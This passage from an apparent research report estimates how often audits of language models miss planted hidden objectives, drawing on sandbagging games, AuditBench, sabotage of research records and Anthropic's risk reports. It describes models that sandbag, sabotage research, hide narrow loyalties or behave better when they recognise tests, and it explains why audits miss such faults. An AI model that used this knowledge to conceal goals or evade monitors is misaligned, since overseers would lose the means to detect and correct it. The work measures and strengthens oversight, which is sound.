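| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | The same team | The same models | 80 more person-hours | Also training the models | 1 of 2 (1–99%) | 2 of 3 (9–99%) |
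| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an auditing agent | 3 saboteurs, 2 sound | 2 hours | About 2,100 scored conversations | 0 of 3 (0–71%) | 0 of 2 (0–84%) |

The time spent does not explain the results. The blue team did worse than chance in phase one with 32 person-hours per model, while Bowman made no mistakes with 24 minutes per model. His models were not trying to hide, which gives the adversary view some support. But the tests also differed in the kind of fault, the auditor and the way the models were built, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to concealment. In the sandbagging games, the red team's extra effort raised false alarms from none of three to all three but left misses at one of two.

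A company wants to know the average chance that an auditing team misses an objective, across all the auditors it might use and all the objectives its models might have. Marks's game tested four teams on one model with a single objective, so it cannot show whether other objectives are harder to find. The sandbagging game tested one team on five models, two of them faulty, so it cannot show whether another team would have done better.

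Suppose that audits miss 25% of objectives, either by chance or because the same quarter of objectives defeats every team. In either case, one team that audited a hundred different models would miss the objective in about 25. If four equally equipped teams audited the same model, they would often disagree if misses happened by chance, but always agree if the same objectives defeated every team. Having several teams audit one model can therefore show whether a second audit would help, but estimating how often one audit fails requires many models. Marks's teams disagreed, but they had different access, so their disagreement does not show that misses happen by chance.

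Combining the tests does not solve the problem, because the overall miss rate depends mainly on how hard the testers made the faults to find, just as the miss rate at a checkpoint depends on who packs the test bag. Counting the final sandbagging game once, people missed 3 of 11 planted faults, or 27%, with an interval of 6–61%.

A useful estimate would take far more work. To measure a miss rate of about 30% to within 10 percentage points either way, researchers would need

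*n* ≈ 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 81

different planted objectives. At 32 person-hours each, that is about 2,600 person-hours, before anyone audits a sound model.

### A larger test on research records

Shenoy and colleagues came closer to this scale by having people audit records of AI safety experiments. One researcher carried out 10 projects honestly and then repeated them with sabotage, producing 10 sound records and 12 sabotaged ones. The 25 auditors knew that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. Each record received three to six audits.

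After 90 minutes, the median auditor put the probability of sabotage at 54% for sabotaged records and 40% for sound ones. If we count 54% or more as an accusation, the auditors missed 49% of the sabotaged records and accused 31% of the sound ones. With the threshold at 30%, they missed only 18% but accused 73% of the sound ones. These results correspond to a d′ of between 0.3 and 0.5, compared with about 1.4 for the radiologists who read mammograms in the Boston clinic. The area under the ROC curve was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77. Guessing would produce an area of 0.5, which is within that interval, so the auditors may not have been able to tell the records apart at all.

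The miss rate rises when auditors have to say what was wrong. Auditors had 155 opportunities to identify a particular fault. They missed it in 74% of cases, partly identified it in 9%, and diagnosed it well enough to fix in only 17%. Even when the fault was serious enough to change the experiment's main conclusion, they fully diagnosed it only about a fifth of the time.

The tests define success differently, which matters when we compare them. Bowman only had to identify which models were saboteurs, while Marks's teams had to work out their model's objective. An auditor who suspected a model for the wrong reason would succeed by the first definition but not the second. Even a suspicion with the wrong explanation could be useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, since it might delay the release until someone finds the right explanation.

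More time may have helped auditors a little. The area under the curve rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, but the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no improvement. Auditors identified fewer of the faults when the researcher could choose which experiments to sabotage than when the researcher had to sabotage every one. Shenoy and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. It fits the adversary view, because a saboteur with a choice can avoid the experiments in which a fault would stand out.

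All the sabotage came from one person, and the auditors ranged widely in experience.

### Audits run by software

Unlike people, software can play the same game many times. Anthropic gave Marks's game to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the game in 13% of single runs. When many agents worked in parallel and another program combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

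If each run had an independent 13% chance of finding the objective, at least one of four runs would find it 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴ = 0.43). Many agents together did no better than four independent runs would. Either they tended to fail in the same way, or the program that combined their findings rejected some right answers. Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agent, so its success rates may be higher than they would be on a new model. Some of its failures, such as losing track of a long investigation, were unlike those of people.

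The Anthropic agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many possibly worrying conversations, which a person then had to read.

AuditBench tests far more models. With ordinary chat alone, its investigating agent failed to name the hidden behaviour in 64.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent one extra tool at a time. The most useful tools used a second AI model to supply many varied prompts and got the audited model to write something other than its usual replies.

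| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour identified | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Varied prompts for the model to write the user's side | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Varied opening words for the model's answer | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Activations pushed towards honest answers | 22.3% | 77.7% |

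Without the second AI model to write the prompts, the same three ways of questioning did not help, with success rates of 34.5–35.0%. The agent often did not use them. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the audited model continue a text, it never did.

The way a model acquired its behaviour mattered about as much as the tool. Some models had learned it from documents that described it, and others from example conversations. Each kind had a version that was more resistant to questioning and one that was less. Averaged over all tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent worse. The 64.5% figure therefore depends on the mix of models, just as the average miss rate for lung tumours depended on how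 many tumours lay behind other structures.

Some behaviours were also easier to find than others. Sheshadri and colleagues explain in their summary that flattery and self-promotion appear in nearly every answer, so the agent could find them by chatting. The agent rarely noticed a model that praised only Anthropic researchers, because the model behaved normally unless the user seemed to work there. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which audits from the outside failed to detect a model's loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom it favoured.

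An audit's success also depends on how freely the model talks about its fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with a planted bias about race, gender or age in a clinical setting. The auditing agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that stated their bias more readily (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly). Such audits would lose much of their evidence if a model had learned to keep quiet about its bias.

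These success rates may overstate how well real audits would do, because the AuditBench agent had ten guesses and every model it examined had a planted behaviour. Some of its lists may have included the right answer without much evidence, since behaviours like flattery are obvious guesses. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on a model without any planted behaviour. An automated auditor read the model's answers and had to describe its hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. The auditor correctly found none in 49% of attempts with one prompt and 53% with another. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor was rarely right. Most of the false alarms were vague, harmless-sounding goals that could be attributed to almost any model.

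The rates may also be too low, because the AuditBench agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and could write only a fixed amount of text before it had to answer. In the test on research records, two stronger models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, fully diagnosed 32% and 26% of the faults, compared with 17% for human auditors who had AI help. The area under the curve was 0.73 for Fable 5.1 and 0.74 for Astra, against 0.59 for people. Unlike the people, the models could not run experiments to test their suspicions. But the difference for each model is within the range that chance could produce, so the models are only likely to outperform people at this task.

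People and AI auditors also found different things. GPT-5.6 Sol fully diagnosed two faults that no person had identified even in part. Combining audits helped both groups. On a scale that gives half credit for a partial diagnosis, one human audit scored 22% on average, two combined scored 34%, and all the human audits of a record combined scored 47%. These combined scores assume that somebody could pick out the right diagnoses from the wrong ones, and that step seems to have gone wrong for Anthropic's parallel agents.

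### What the interpretability tools added

In AuditBench, tools that read or change a model's activations helped only on the easiest models. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and resisted questioning less, the average success rate was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on similar models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the more resistant models.

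A few gains were much larger than the average. One type of model was subtly hostile to the regulation of AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it did so in 15 with each of two tools that did not look inside the model, the varied opening words and the varied texts to continue. None of the interpretability tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. The agent found that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another when it had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent an idea of what to test next.

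One reason may be that most of these tools analyse the model's activations on 50 general questions. A behaviour that depends on who is asking may not show up in those activations, just as a tumour does not show up in a scan of a different part of the body.

The games with human auditors give a more favourable impression, but the evidence is mainly from hindsight. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to its agent's successes in Marks's game. In the first phase of the final sandbagging game, probes trained to recognise deception gave clearly raised scores for Cedar, the model the team missed. Taylor and colleagues say the probes were arguably the team's best method. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits in other models and did not work on Oak at all.

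After that game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on the two sandbagging models. They found some suspicious features, such as one related to giving incorrect information, but disagreed about whether these would have helped a team that did not know the answer. A related feature might also have led the team to suspect a model that was not sandbagging, because the ordinary model that the two were made from showed a strong feature for refusing unethical requests during the tests.

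The copy of Marks's model poses the same difficulty. One autoencoder feature became active whenever the model exploited a flaw in the reward model, whether by recommending a film or by adding decimal places. It also responded to the training documents that described the flaws. An auditor would have to discover this link between the model's habits. But the feature also responded to chemistry and to technology in general, so an auditor could easily have overlooked it. The researchers who found the feature knew the model's objective, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not.

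### How audits miss

Some audits fail because the auditor settles on an idea too early. Anthropic's agent did this in Marks's game, and Anthropic responded by running several agents in parallel. A tool can also supply the wrong idea. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent access to summaries of Petri's conversations, which mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage. Runs that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as runs with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which the chat-only runs almost never asked about. With the summaries, the agent found a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but it found concealment motivated by animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

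Auditors' expectations can mislead them. In the sandbagging game, one of the models that was not sandbagging was a disguised copy of the weak model that the blue team used as its trusted baseline. The team thought there was a 95% chance that this copy was sandbagging. They expected the models under test to be more capable than the baseline, so when the copy repeated commands that had already failed, the team thought it was underperforming on purpose.

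In other audits, the evidence is lost when the results are summarised. In Treutlein and colleagues' test, the software scored each conversation and usually detected sabotage where it occurred, but two of the three saboteurs had about the same average scores as the sound models. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, for example, the average is only 2.08. The sound models also behaved erratically, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish from them. The average scores of all three saboteurs would have stood out against those of an ordinary released model with fewer oddities.

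Bowman avoided the problem by reading the conversations with the highest scores. A category for bizarre behaviour was especially useful, though it was not meant to measure sabotage. Reading the worst cases works only if a single conversation is enough to reveal the sabotage. A model that does its work slightly badly every time produces no such conversation, because each mistake looks accidental. To catch it, an auditor would need to use averages, for example to compare its scores with those of a model known to be trying. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their auditing agents do this well.

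The auditor may also see the evidence and fail to understand or trust it. The blue team noticed the raised probe scores for Cedar but gave them little weight, because it could not tell what the probes were responding to and saw that some of their alarms were false. In the terms of the eye-tracking studies, this was a decision error, since the team looked at the evidence and dismissed it. Oak in phase two was closer to a search error, because the team never ran the one test that would have exposed it.

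AuditBench has examples of misreading too. One type of model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery and named the wrong behaviour. Auditors of research records often listed the correct fault with a low probability, alongside several wrong ones. The scoring gave them full credit, but a colleague acting on the list would not have known which fault to fix.

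An auditor can also find only part of a behaviour. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, some models had learned a behaviour by training on the answers of another model that already had it. The automated auditor often described one of them as an advocate for animal welfare but did not notice that the model withheld information from users who might harm animals. The description was true, but it left out what could hurt a user. Anyone designing a test of audits has to decide whether to count such an answer as a miss.

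All these failures involve faults that researchers planted, and how a fault is planted affects the results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that the measured value of an interpretability tool can vary greatly with how the test model was trained, and that nobody knows whether the gains carry over to behaviours that arise on their own. The AuditBench results support the first point, since the same tools helped with one type of model and hindered with another.

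## What the human rates imply for an audit that finds nothing

When an audit finds nothing, either the model is sound or the auditors missed something. To judge which is more likely, we need to know how often auditors miss problems, and the direct tests of audits are too small to tell us. Miss rates from older kinds of human inspection could help, depending on how closely an audit resembles them.

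### Four inspections compared

The last column of the table shows whether each feature probably raises or lowers an audit's miss rate, and how good the evidence is. "Inferred" means the evidence comes mainly from people inspecting something other than a model.

| | Radiologist reading a screening mammogram | Airport screener | Code reviewer | Auditor of a language model | Probable effect on the audit's miss rate |
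|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the inspector know the target in advance? | Mostly | Yes, from a list of prohibited items | Partly, since any defect counts | No, since any unwanted goal counts | Raises it (strong evidence, inferred) |
| How rare is the target? | About 1 in 200 | About 2 firearms per million passengers in 1999 | Unknown | Unknown | Raises it if hidden objectives are rare (strong in laboratories, weaker at work, inferred) |
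| Does anyone hide it? | No | Yes | Seldom | Possibly | Raises it if so (suggestive, partly from audits) |
| How long does the inspector have? | A minute or two | Seconds per bag | Minutes to hours | Hours to weeks | Lowers it (weak, partly from audits) |
| Can the inspector re-examine the object or experiment on it? | Yes, with more scans or a biopsy | Yes, by searching the bag | Yes, by running the program | Yes, by questioning, altering or retraining the model | Lowers it (moderate, partly from audits) |
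| Does the inspector learn of misses? | Sometimes, years later | At once for projected images, rarely for real items | Sometimes, when a flaw surfaces | Almost never | Raises it a little (weak, inferred) |

The first row has the best support. In both the MRI study and the 2022 code review experiment, people missed far less when they were told what to look for. Without such a hint, software audits missed one model's secret loyalty.

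It is harder to tell whether a target is being hidden in a model than in a suitcase, because a model could evade an audit just by behaving better in conversations that look like tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools found signs in about 29% of Claude Mythos Preview's test transcripts that the model suspected a test but had not written this down. Recognising 29% of tests would not protect a model much if it misbehaved freely in the rest, because an auditor with 2,100 conversations would still have about 1,490 in which to catch it. The danger is greater if the model recognises nearly all tests, or exactly the ones that matter, such as staged chances to sabotage safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when prompted. Neither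 Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 sabotaged research unprompted in these tests, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the tests.

Auditors can suppress internal features that might lead a model to treat a conversation as a test, a countermeasure that airport screeners don't have. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, staff ran most of their important evaluations both with and without this suppression.

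Interpretability researchers also spent several person-weeks on Opus 4.6, thousands of times as long as a radiologist spends on a mammogram. But a mammogram is a fixed set of images, while a model can have any conversation, so auditors still see a far smaller share of a model's possible behavior than a radiologist sees of a mammogram.

Four factors in the table raise the miss rate and two lower it, but we cannot add them together. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects in audits, and the effects depend on one another. For example, the freedom to experiment helps only an auditor who has time for the right experiment, and the blue team did not have that time with Oak.

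### Why the human rates have no useful average

Inspectors' miss rates have varied widely. Radiologists who knew that every brain scan contained an aneurysm missed 3% of the first ones. Garland's readers missed about 30% of diseased chest films, and American airport checkpoints in 2015 missed about 95% of the test items.

Philosophers of probability call this difficulty the reference class problem. We estimate the chance of a single event from how often similar events turn out the same way, but the event belongs to many groups with different frequencies. A 60-year-old who smokes and cycles to work, for example, belongs with 60-year-olds, smokers and cyclists, whose death rates differ. An audit is like code review because the auditor can run the thing inspected, like the gorilla study because the target is unspecified, and perhaps like a covert test because something may be hiding. Choosing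 one group means deciding which similarity matters most, and the transfer, task-specific and adversary views disagree about that.

Averaging the miss rates does not avoid the choice among them. The mean of 3%, 30% and 95% is 43%. If we replace the 2015 airport result with the 20% from 1987, the mean falls to 18%, although audits have not changed. An average of miss rates is meaningful when its cases are a sample of the cases we care about, and no one chose these studies that way. A weighted average would have to reflect how often an audit resembles each kind of inspection, which we don't know.

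A more promising comparison would leave the human rates aside and use only audits of models with planted faults, sorted by how widely the fault operates and whether the model conceals it. Most of the evidence from such audits comes from a developer's efforts to show that its audits work.

### How Anthropic uses audits as evidence

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a later catastrophe by acting against its makers, for instance by corrupting safety research. One of the report's three main claims was that the model probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. The audit behind this claim used well over a dozen behavioural tests and hundreds of hours of people talking with the model, but made no significant use of interpretability tools.

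Anthropic gave no miss rate for the audit of Opus 4. It expected that it had missed or misdescribed significant traits, and its staff could not agree on a probability for the overall risk. Its confidence that the model had no persistent dangerous goals came largely from the variety of methods it had tried and the transcripts its staff had seen. It took some further assurance from two exercises in which the same methods had caught planted faults, which it called "prima facie evidence" of a reasonable ability to detect such behaviour.

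Later work did expose one problem the audit had underestimated. The audit found that Opus 4 usually pushed back when a simulated user described a delusion. A larger investigation after release found that the model became less reliable in long conversations and sometimes ended up affirming the delusion. This wasn't a hidden objective, but it shows how an audit that mostly examines the early part of a conversation can miss a trait.

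The outside reviewer was METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was very low, but says Anthropic may have overstated the strength of the planted-fault exercises. METR was not surprised that auditors, especially those with the training data, caught behaviours "as broad, common, easily-triggered and surprising" as the planted ones. It thought the exercises revealed little about rarer or more sophisticated faults.

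METR also questioned whether the absence of suspicious written reasoning was reassuring. Training that penalises a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to leave them out. Anthropic at first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning, but when METR asked for details, it looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The problem may have continued. According to Zvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 discloses that graders had seen quite a lot of models' written reasoning.

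The February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 goes further towards a miss rate. Anthropic writes there that its methods catch "at least the large majority of concerning behaviors studied", though in weaker models. The claim rests on four exercises:

| Exercise | Models with a planted fault | Models whose fault the audit caught |
|---|---|---|
| Marks's 2025 game | 1 | 1 (by three of four teams) |
| Auditing agent alone | 10 | 7 |
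| Models trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating | 4 | 4 |
| Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs | 3 | 3 |

Together the audits missed 3 of 18 models, or 17%, with an exact 95% interval of 4–41%. This is not Anthropic's figure, and it pools very different tests. It also uses the better result where there was more than one, since the agent alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. One of the three faults the agent missed was a habit of quietly doing poor research, which could pass for a lack of ability and which Anthropic considers relevant to sabotage. Marks's game was the only test in which Anthropic went to great lengths to make a fault hard to find, and Anthropic has not fully repeated the exercises with its newest tools or its most capable models.

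False alarms are also a possible problem. A brief human review found highly concerning deception in all four models trained on flawed tasks, but it also found milder concerning behaviour in all four comparison models. Anthropic attributes the milder behaviour to how it built the comparison models.

Anthropic thinks it "likely, though not certain" that the researchers doing interpretability work on Opus 4.6 would have caught a misaligned goal that was active in many contexts. It does not think it likely that they would have caught one that was inactive in the contexts they studied, and it expects behaviour planted by tampering with the training data to be especially hard to catch. The rest of the report therefore assumes that Opus 4.6 may have rare faults that nobody has discovered.

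Anthropic also relies on the results for one model when it assesses the next. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 refers to the earlier finding that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning properties in Opus 5. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to an earlier case. Anthropic prepared no new risk report for Opus 4.8 on the grounds that it did not go beyond Mythos Preview in ability, yet Opus 4.8 scored higher on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Relying on a similar model is sensible if the earlier audit was right, but if that audit missed something both models share, the miss carries over, as it does when a radiologist trusts a colleague's earlier report.

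In 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems during security tests, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had overlooked. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not know of it when it published its February report on that model. The agents missed this incident because they never read the transcripts, not because they misjudged them. Breaking into a system during a test does not establish that a model has a hidden objective, and one miss among four known incidents is not an estimate of the miss rate, since there may be others that no one has found.

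### A range for two kinds of objective

A miss rate of roughly 5–40% seems reasonable for objectives that operate widely and that the model does little to conceal. Most of the 18 models had objectives of this kind, and the interval for their miss rate runs from 4% to 41%. Human inspectors working in good conditions still missed 3% to 6%.

For objectives that are narrow or well concealed, a miss rate of something like 50–95% is more plausible. The blue team missed one of two sandbagging models in each phase, the AuditBench agent failed in 78% of runs on its hardest type of model, and Anthropic itself does not expect to catch goals that stay inactive. This second range is a judgement based on few human auditors and a good deal of automated auditing.

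The overall miss rate depends on how common each kind is. If a share *w* of hidden objectives are narrow or concealed, and audits miss a share *b* of the broad ones and *c* of the others, then

overall miss rate = (1 − *w*)*b* + *wc*.

With the ranges above, the overall miss rate is about 10–46% if one hidden objective in ten is narrow or concealed, and 46–90% if nine in ten are. Since nobody knows this share, *w*, companies can't defend an overall range much tighter than 10–90%. They can defend a tighter one only for a particular kind of objective.

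### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective and that audits never accuse a sound model. With a miss rate of 30%, 30 of the faulty models pass, along with all 900 sound ones. A model that passes then has a 30 in 930 chance of having a hidden objective, or 3.2%. If the audits also raise false alarms, so that only 40% of sound models pass, the 30 faulty models sit among 360 sound ones and the chance is 7.7%. In general, if *p* is the share of models with a hidden objective, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of passing models that have one is

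*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

The next table gives this share for three values of *p*. Its last row uses the results of the human auditors of research records in Shenoy and colleagues' test, with 54% as the threshold for an accusation.

| Miss rate | Sound models that pass | Remaining risk if 1% of models have a hidden objective | If 10% do | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
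| 30% | 100% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 95% | 100% | 0.95% | 9.5% | 49% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.75% | 7.7% | 43% |
| 49% | 69% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 42% |

A clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by *m* / (1 − *f*). When this ratio is close to 1, the company has learned almost nothing from the audit. For Shenoy and colleagues' auditors it was 0.71. Lowering their threshold to 30% would have cut the miss rate from 49% to 18%, but they would then have cleared only 27% of the sound records. The ratio would have been 0.67, so a clean report would have been hardly more informative. In the first phase of the final sandbagging game, the only model the blue team cleared was sandbagging, so a clean report was misleading.

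If 10% of models have a hidden objective, and an audit misses 30% of these and raises no false alarms, a model that passes one audit has a 3.2% chance of having a hidden objective. A second clean audit would cut that to 1.0% if misses are random. But if the auditors' tools cannot detect 20% of hidden objectives, and the overall miss rate is still 30%, the risk after two clean audits is 2.3%.

No measurement supports the starting 10%, the 1% or the 50%. Anthropic argues that the share is low for models like its recent ones. It cites the clean record of its earlier models and experiments in which small changes to normal training did not readily produce a persistent bad goal. It also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate each training environment for Opus 4.6 from 0 to 100 on how much it might reward seeking power, and none scored above 18. But Opus 4.5 may have shared blind spots with the people who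 built the environments.

The record of earlier models is also a weak guide to the share of models with hidden objectives. Even if a company had released ten models and any hidden objective would have come to light, ten clean records would be compatible with a share of up to 31%, by the same exact method as before. Anthropic's bowling essay acknowledges that prior beliefs about misalignment make numerical estimates of its strategy uncertain.

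### Planting models in real audits

Companies could measure the miss rate by mixing planted models into real audits, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Proposals so far stop somewhat short of this. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic suggests that researchers who know every check should build a misaligned model designed to survive all of them and then take a pretend harmful action. If they succeed, the checks are inadequate, but Anthropic counts a failure as only indirect evidence of safety because so many other misaligned models are possible. This exercise finds weak points, but it cannot measure how often ordinary audits fail.

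METR recommended testing Anthropic's monitoring software against model organisms or already identified incidents. METR considered trying this with examples of misbehaviour it had collected itself, but dropped the idea because the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect. Planted cases need to resemble the faults the audit is supposed to catch.

A planted model would be hard to disguise as a new release. But an altered copy could pass as an earlier version saved during training, and Anthropic's audit of Opus 4 covered such versions too. Auditors would know only that some of the versions they examined over the year had been altered.

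The altered copies would also have to behave normally in other respects. The saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained were erratic enough to stand out from an ordinary released model, and copies like them would make the audit look more effective than it is. Some sound copies should have harmless oddities, so that the test also measures false alarms.

The TSA's experience suggests that an outside group should choose the planted objectives and hold the answer key, even if company staff have to train the models. The group should decide in advance what counts as a miss, and report results separately for broad, narrow and concealed objectives. One person at the company would also need to know which models had planted objectives, so that finding one did not delay a real release or set off an emergency.

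A small programme could quickly reveal a bad audit. If the true miss rate were 50%, the chance of finding all of ten planted objectives would be about one in a thousand. Showing that an audit is good takes longer. The miss rate could still be as high as 31% after ten cases with no misses, 17% after 20 and 12% after 30. At several person-weeks of interpretability work per model, 30 cases would take a few people a year or more, though several companies could share the work.

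Records of models with planted objectives could also affect later models. Early versions of Opus 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, probably because the published transcripts had ended up in the training data. Developers would have to keep the records out of future training data, for example by marking the documents so that software can filter them out. Otherwise a later model could learn what auditors look for.
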